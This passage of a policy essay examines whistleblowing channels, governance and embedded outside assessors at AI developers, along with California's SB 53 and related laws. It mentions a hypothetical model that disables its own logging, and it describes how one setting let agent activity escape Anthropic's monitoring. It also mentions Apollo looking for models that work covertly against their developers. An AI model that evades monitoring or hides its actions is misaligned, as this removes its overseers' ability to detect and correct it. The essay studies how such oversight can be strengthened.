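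Staff can also reach the directors through the report on model risks that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company invites internal criticism of each draft. Once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust together with the internal feedback. If nobody edits that feedback, the directors can read an objection in the objector's own words, though only after the executives have made their decision. At least 200 employees also receive the final report without redactions, so someone is more likely to notice if an awkward result is left out.

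This reporting process covers only breaches of the policy. A model switching off its own log might not be a breach, so the engineer would have to use one of the company's other channels. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) found that Anthropic had not published the rules for those channels. Anthropic (2026) records in its change log that a March update added a way to ask informally about a possible violation. That should help someone who has seen something odd and isn't sure whether it counts as a violation.

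### Complaints about Anthropic's founders

A public online exchange in 2024 exposed a weakness in Anthropic's internal reporting channel. An employee explained that anonymous reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. Anyone who didn't trust him could report to the board instead, where the director responsible was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

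Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum that many AI safety researchers read, asked whether any director's incentives were meaningfully separate from those of the two Amodeis. He wanted to know whether criticism of the Amodeis would get a fair hearing from someone who could act on it. The employee would have been comfortable raising a concern with either Amodei in person, but agreed to suggest adding another director as a recipient.

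*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post, lists the four board members at the time as the two Amodeis, Yasmin Razavi and Jay Kreps. Someone in the exchange understood that the Trust had formally selected Kreps and that investors had chosen Razavi. Two directors were therefore from outside the family, but the official reporting channel did not lead to them.

The employee also pointed out that the Trust would appoint a majority of the board from late 2024. A commenter in a later discussion, *The Time article is materially wrong about a bunch of stuff*, believed that the Trust had been able to appoint a majority for almost a year but had not yet done so. A majority would help only if reports reached a director the Trust had chosen.

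Jared Kaplan, another founder, was the Responsible Scaling Officer when Anthropic first published its reporting policy in December 2025. Complaints about him still went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, more than a year after Habryka's question. The July 2026 rules require at least one recipient of such a complaint to be a board member. Either Dario or Daniela Amodei would meet this requirement while serving as a director. The requirement applies only to complaints about the officer, and the published rules do not guarantee a recipient outside the company's management for a complaint about the chief executive.

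Since April 2026 the Trust has had a right to regular briefings, and it can ask for an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic could answer Habryka more fully by having a trustee, or a director chosen by the Trust, receive complaints about the founders.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outsiders know much less about the other large developers. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind named several internal councils that could review the response when a model reached a warning threshold, including its AGI Safety Council, which deals with risks from very advanced AI. The framework provided for escalating test results but did not say what an employee could do if a council dismissed their concern. That employee would have to rely on Google's general channels, such as a manager or the ethics helpline.

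In January 2026, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not published a whistleblowing policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because the policy applies only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, since OpenAI's published policy also covers only people who work for OpenAI. Keeping the rules private can also hurt staff, because prospective employees can't compare companies and outside lawyers can't point out gaps.

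The table compares the published routes.

| Report | Who reads it first | Who can stop it | Deadline | Where the reporter can go next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety concern | Compliance, or a manager in ordinary discussion | Compliance, by finding that the right people are already deciding | None | No internal appeal; a public authority |
| OpenAI, misconduct | The reporter's choice, including a manager, HR, Legal or Compliance | The investigating team | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days | No internal appeal; a public authority |
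| Anthropic, breach of the scaling policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Whoever investigates, though the board gets a quarterly update | "Promptly" | Another recipient; a director if the complaint is about the officer |
| Google DeepMind | Not published | Not published | Not published | Google's general channels |
| Meta and xAI | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

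The 30-minute rule covers severe alerts from OpenAI's monitoring tools, but there is no deadline for a safety concern from one of its researchers, even if the researcher has spent days checking the result before reporting it.

### How the companies' frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers on 65 weighted criteria, based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a percentage score, the passages that support the score and suggestions for improvement.

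The overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score among the 12 on each criterion would have reached 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, at 20% against 75%. Companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by adopting one another's practices.

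OpenAI scored 25% on speak-up culture, meaning whether staff can raise concerns safely. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk, for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% on that measure, and the median was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These scores rate documents, so a company with a frank culture would still score badly if its framework was vague, and a detailed procedure could score well even if nobody trusted it. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Some of the documents have since changed. OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns a month after the study, and Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. The 25% is best read as a judgement that OpenAI's framework promised little about speaking up in 2025, and it doesn't measure how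 safe staff felt doing so.

### An auditor who answers to the board

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that each developer have an internal audit team that reports to the board and is independent of senior management. Banks and other large companies already have such teams. In the model Schuett uses, managers handle the risks of their own work, specialist risk and compliance staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works.

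Without repeating the engineer's tests, an auditor at the invented company could pick ten recent test reports, compare each with the line that reached the chief executive, and tell the directors what managers had left out. This would reveal softened warnings even if nobody complained. It could also supply the evidence that accident inquiries lack, because the auditor would see how managers had edited good news as well as bad.

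Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Staff at OpenAI could then report first to someone who answers to the directors. The company may already notify the board's audit committee about serious misconduct, but its policy doesn't mention the committee in connection with safety concerns.

He acknowledges that audits slow people down, that management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. NASA's safety staff largely depended on management for money. To avoid this, the audit committee would need to control the auditors' budget, pay and promotion. Finding skilled auditors may be harder, because few people can both audit a large company and recognise a model that is hiding its abilities.

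### A design that has to give an answer

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, designed a more demanding system for a case in which the US government ran the development of highly advanced AI. Technical teams would have to report to the project's leadership at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever they had increased the effective computing power behind a model by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list. The same reports would go to an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team, so no single recipient could withhold a report.

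The factor by which computing power must grow before each new report determines how often leaders hear from the teams. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's framework had used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. If a project increased its computing power 10,000-fold, leaders would receive 13, six and five reports, respectively. The listed abilities would trigger a report well before they became dangerous enough to require a pause, giving leaders some time to think.

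Because these triggers are fixed, engineers do not have to decide whether a result is worth an executive's time. Like CRITIC's categories, however, the triggers cover only dangers listed in advance.

For urgent dangers, the design includes an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, with regular drills. Any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could also have a training run halted at once by telling a designated senior colleague, who would simply carry out the instruction. This colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams, and extending it would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Every request would still pass through the colleague on duty, so the project would need a deputy in case that person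 couldn't be reached.

For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent procedure meant to resolve the disagreement, not just inform leaders of it. She models it on the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews an employee's technical objection. Panel members should ideally know the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. In her version, a surrogate could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal the decision.

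A private company could adopt most of this procedure without a new law. It would have helped Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who wanted a photograph of Columbia's wing and believed he needed better data before asking again, because a panel could have asked the managers why they didn't want the photograph. It would also cover warnings that executives have heard and rejected, which OpenAI's review largely doesn't. But a surrogate can't conceal the identity of an employee who is the only person to have seen a result, and the panel would need to reach a decision before the release. The panel may also rule that the managers were right, so a resolution doesn't have to satisfy the employee.

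### What happens when companies use hotlines

Nobody has tested either proposal at an AI developer. The nearest large body of evidence comes from ordinary companies' hotlines. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, draws on more than 1.2 million internal reports from US public companies. The reports came through NAVEX, which runs reporting systems and also supplies the tool Anthropic uses for anonymous reports.

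Stubben and Welch found that when a company's use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher, it had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements, so a large number of reports may not be a sign of a badly run company.

The link may not be causal. Good managers could both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, in which case a badly run company would gain little from a better hotline. All the companies in the data already had a reporting system, so the comparison is between heavy and light use. The reports also dealt largely with ordinary workplace matters, such as harassment, theft and accounting. A channel that works for reporting a bullying manager may not work for reporting an ambiguous test result that only a few people understand. Because Stubben and Welch measured lawsuits and settlements, their results can't show whether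 hotlines prevent rare disasters.

A board that sees very few reports should worry that staff don't know about the reporting system or don't trust it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. The system may also not work. When Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of about 250 companies, he found obstacles to reporting at roughly a fifth of them. A developer could check its own hotline by sending a test message and timing the reply.

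Reporting internally can also be risky. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In 2021, 75% of its successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, but internal reporters accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases it documented. These percentages describe different groups. If they described the same group, internal reporters would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the regulator, but the true ratio could be quite different. Some gap is expected anyway, because a company can't easily punish somebody it doesn't know about. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, recommend anonymous reporting for a similar government programme. However, they studied only people who spoke up, and anonymity might be most helpful to people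 who never did.

### Whether more channels mean more noise

Report volumes at ordinary companies suggest that busy executives need not neglect a new reporting channel, which is the risk implied by Simon's argument about attention. NAVEX's benchmark for 2023 was a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees, and companies substantiated about 45% of the reports they investigated. At the median rate, a developer with 5,000 employees would get about 79 reports a year, or three every two weeks, and most would be about personnel matters. Even ten times as many would be only about 15 a week, which one competent person could read.

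Like the separate safety channel in the earlier example, such a hotline can work with a lenient reader who passes on doubtful reports. But the NAVEX figures come from ordinary businesses, and AI researchers who regularly argue about safety might send many more reports that turn out to be differences of opinion. It would be better to send those to a panel of specialists than to the chief executive.

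False alarms are a more serious objection when a report automatically stops work. If staff on Hastings-Woodhouse's project halted training 20 times a year and 19 of the halts were false alarms, the project would lose at most 19 hours a year to them as long as reviewers cleared each one within an hour. If each took two days to clear, the project would lose more than five weeks, and managers would soon start discouraging staff from halting training. The project would need enough reviewers on call, including at weekends, to clear each false alarm within an hour.

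Extra channels can also cause a report to go uninvestigated. An Anthropic employee might write to both the Responsible Scaling Officer and another executive, and each might assume that the other was investigating. A shared log would prevent this if every report in it had a number, a named owner and a date for the next reply. If the directors had direct access to the log, they could see which reports were overdue without waiting for the quarterly update.

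## Whistleblower laws and outside assessors

OpenAI and Anthropic can change their own reporting policies at any time. A law can set a minimum that companies must meet, and outside assessors can look for problems that nobody has reported. California has had such a law since January 2026, and both companies began trying outside assessors that year.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects whistleblowers through section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a frontier AI developer may not stop "covered employees" from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's transparency rules. It also may not retaliate against employees who make these reports. The transparency rules require large developers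 to publish a safety framework and follow it. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law and AI, describes this definition as unclear because a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The definition excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. An older California law protects every employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53, so the definition matters most when an employee reports a danger that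 doesn't involve a violation.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Every month, they must update the person who made the report on the investigation and what they have done in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, though they do not have to share them with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

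An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that their report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

### Which gatekeepers remain

In the invented company, this channel would bypass the manager, the safety lead and the chief of staff, who each helped weaken the engineer's warning. It would also reach the directors without depending on the chief executive.

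Whoever runs the reporting channel becomes a new gatekeeper, and the Act requires only that the process be "reasonable". LawAI points out that a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. Whoever has the job would read each report first, influence how seriously the company investigates it, and prepare the material that directors see.

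The Act requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses", which suggests the original words, but it does not expressly rule out a summary. LawAI believes the quarterly sharing gives the board an accurate overview, but that depends on whether the company shares the full text or a summary. Directors who receive only the line "one report on logging, under review" know no more than the chief executive did. They could avoid this by asking for the full text of every report.

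The exception for accused executives is also weaker than it looks. As worded, it lets the company withhold the report from them but doesn't require it to. The person running the channel also has to decide who is accused. If the engineer writes that "leadership" ignored her results, that person has to work out whether she means the chief executive.

Quarterly sharing is also slow. If the release is two weeks away and the directors receive reports every 13 weeks, the chance that a scheduled report arrives before the release is 2 in 13, or about 15%. The company could send an urgent report immediately, but only if the person running the channel saw that it was urgent.

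The engineer's warning might not qualify. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A model that turns off its own log might be evading control, but four unexplained test runs are weak evidence of danger on that scale.

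She could still use the internal channel if she believed in good faith that the danger was real, but LawAI notes that protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" it, which is a higher standard. Somebody with an early and uncertain warning could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and punished her. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent an anonymous report. If only five people have read the test logs, for example, omitting a name does little to hide the sender. The Act does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify the sender.

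### Criticism and use so far

Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the thresholds are so high and vague that they will discourage honest reports and lead to long lawsuits. She also objects that the Act does not specify remedies such as back pay and damages. LawAI shares the worry that the high threshold for catastrophic risk will discourage reports. But it regards "reasonable cause" as a standard that favours whistleblowers, and reads the Act as giving them the remedies already in the Labor Code, including damages.

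Those damages matter because the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much every ten or eleven minutes.

An employee who gives up on the company can report a concern to the state, but officials have to understand it. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite a survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded the group that ran the survey, and he and Ganz don't report how many people answered. The attorney general's office had by then announced that it was hiring an AI expert, which suggests that it also saw a lack of expertise.

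It is too early to judge the Act by its use, because the attorney general does not have to produce anonymised annual summaries of employees' reports until 2027. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's criticism of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development". It is not publicly known whether an employee's report contributed to the case. It is also unclear whether the Act would have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, at least for anything they told outside safety groups, because such groups are not on its list of protected recipients.

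### Europe, New York and Congress

The European Union's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. Reports go straight to the regulator, so they bypass every gatekeeper inside the company, and the official who reads them becomes the gatekeeper instead. Developers of these models can also sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code treats informing staff about whistleblower protection and not retaliating against them as signs of a healthy approach to risk.

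Ganz and Koch suggest that American employees might turn to Europe if they can't find an expert authority at home. A European official could investigate the model but might do little to help an engineer whose California employer had fired her.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on the state's general labour law. LawAI describes that law as broader than California's because it covers contractors and dangers to the public that break no law, with no 50-casualty threshold. However, California does more to ensure that directors hear employees' concerns, because it requires a quarterly report to them and New York does not.

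In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They would have to believe in good faith that they had found a security vulnerability or a violation, but the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. That test would be much easier for the hypothetical engineer to meet than California's.

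The newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026 on a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could warn people outside the company without an employee having to risk their career. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, and it had one Republican backer. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

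### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can find problems that no insider has noticed and that no whistleblower could therefore report. In March 2026, a staff member of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity, so it was no longer monitored. Another flaw had left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of hearing about it.

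METR as a whole did not learn everything its assessor had learned. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while some of METR's staff received a redacted version. An assessor's colleagues can help catch mistakes or signs of excessive sympathy with the company, but only in the parts they are allowed to read.

Anthropic went further in October with *An update on independent evaluators*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about a few protected subjects.

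Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR is the only evaluator with this status. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

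OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own agreed scope, and OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. Apollo is looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and Transluce is checking OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. METR is studying OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is writing mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit.

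The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, meant to be ongoing | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| What they can see | Internal tools on a par with risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
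| Whom they can talk to | Staff, much as colleagues would | Approved staff, and others only after involving OpenAI | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| What the company can keep out of print | Narrow categories set beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results about internal-only models |

### Who decides what an assessor sees

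In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Publishing this won't give Transluce the missing evidence, but it will let others see that OpenAI refused a request. Israel's leaders could not see such a refusal in 1973 when they asked about the listening devices.

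Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what it covers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' published terms support much of the criticism.

Limits on whom assessors can talk to may matter more than limits on which documents they can read. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors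 can ask to speak to more people, that such arrangements have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen them.

An approved list can keep an assessor from hearing about a problem that some staff know about. Suppose, as an invented example, that three of the 150 people in the relevant teams know about a problem, and the company approves 20 people to speak to an assessor without knowing who the three are. The chance that at least one of the three is on the list is about 35%. With 60 people on the list, it is 79%. If staff could approach an assessor freely, any of the three could report the problem, and the length of the list would hardly matter.

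A second restriction applies to what employees tell Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's statement that it cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and Sutskever's second-hand evidence about Altman shows why that has some value. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what somebody said, and if few people knew it, the company may be able to guess who said it.

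Assessors also create a bottleneck of their own when they rely on AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, wrote afterwards that the agents the investigators relied on often left out key details or were overconfident, Mother Jones reports. If assessors got more access without more people, they would depend even more heavily on these agents' summaries.

### Where an assessor can take a concern

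*Embedded Assessments* proposes that an assessor's concerns go first to a senior employee, then to an oversight body and, as a last resort, to the government. At Anthropic, the senior employee could be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for the company's response. The oversight body could be OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A report to the government would be largely unredacted, and the agreement would specify in advance what would justify a report and which agency would receive it.

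The first recipient may have reasons to play down a difficult finding, or too little influence to get anyone to act on it. The second level addresses these problems only if the assessor can bypass the employee and the oversight body has the power to act. The paper does not specify which criteria should trigger escalation, and an assessor who needs the company's goodwill for the next assessment may interpret a vague threshold in the company's favor.

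Transluce's agreement covers part of this scheme. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and, if they don't resolve them, directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive the complete findings without redactions, so no executive has to decide that a finding is important enough for the directors to see. The published terms do not include a route to the government.

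The law gives outside assessors little help in raising concerns. Ganz and Koch write that legislators cut protections for outside evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute, and that non-disclosure agreements can forbid evaluators to take a concern to a regulator or even to the company's own board. *Embedded Assessments* therefore recommends writing exceptions for whistleblowing into the contract, though the company can refuse them.

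The main weakness in Anthropic's comparison of METR with bank examiners is that the examiners are government officials, and the large banks that host them can neither choose them nor send them away. The same is true of the resident inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at every American nuclear plant, with at least two at each. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and points to METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

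METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, so it has one less reason to please the companies it evaluates. The terms Anthropic announced a month after this criticism also let METR publish unwelcome findings. Ending the arrangement after a bad report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. That protection would be weakest at a company that no longer cared what outsiders thought.

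### The companies' reasons for secrecy

METR's review of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, shows the value of outside access and the drawbacks of redaction. In this review, which was separate from the embedded team's work, METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR needed access to the private version to make that comparison.

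Anthropic's redactions then limited how much detail METR could give. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

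The second reason is sound, because a warning could do more harm than good if competitors learn from it how to speed up. The first is harder to assess, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and readers of a redacted report can't tell which passages the company removed for safety and which for business. METR's right to comment on redactions in its embedded work helps, provided the categories stay narrow.

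Companies also worry that courts could demand documents they have shared with outsiders, and that internal messages mix safety discussions with personal information and unrelated strategy. *Embedded Assessments* adds that staff might censor themselves, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, if they knew an assessor was reading. This is a real drawback of giving assessors access to Slack, and they might learn more from private interviews that employees can request themselves.

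Most of these concerns justify limits on what an assessor can publish or take out of the building, but they are weaker reasons to restrict what a vetted assessor can see on a company laptop or whom they can talk to informally. Anthropic's terms largely follow this distinction, whereas OpenAI's restrict access and conversation as well as publication. Model architecture is a difficult exception because it is among a developer's most valuable secrets and may also be relevant to a model's risks.

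Whether a delay is reasonable also depends on the finding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if an assessor finds that a model conceals its actions, publishing this after the model's release is too late to inform the decision to release it. A company could keep the finding confidential until it fixes the problem and still require the assessor to send it to the directors the same day.
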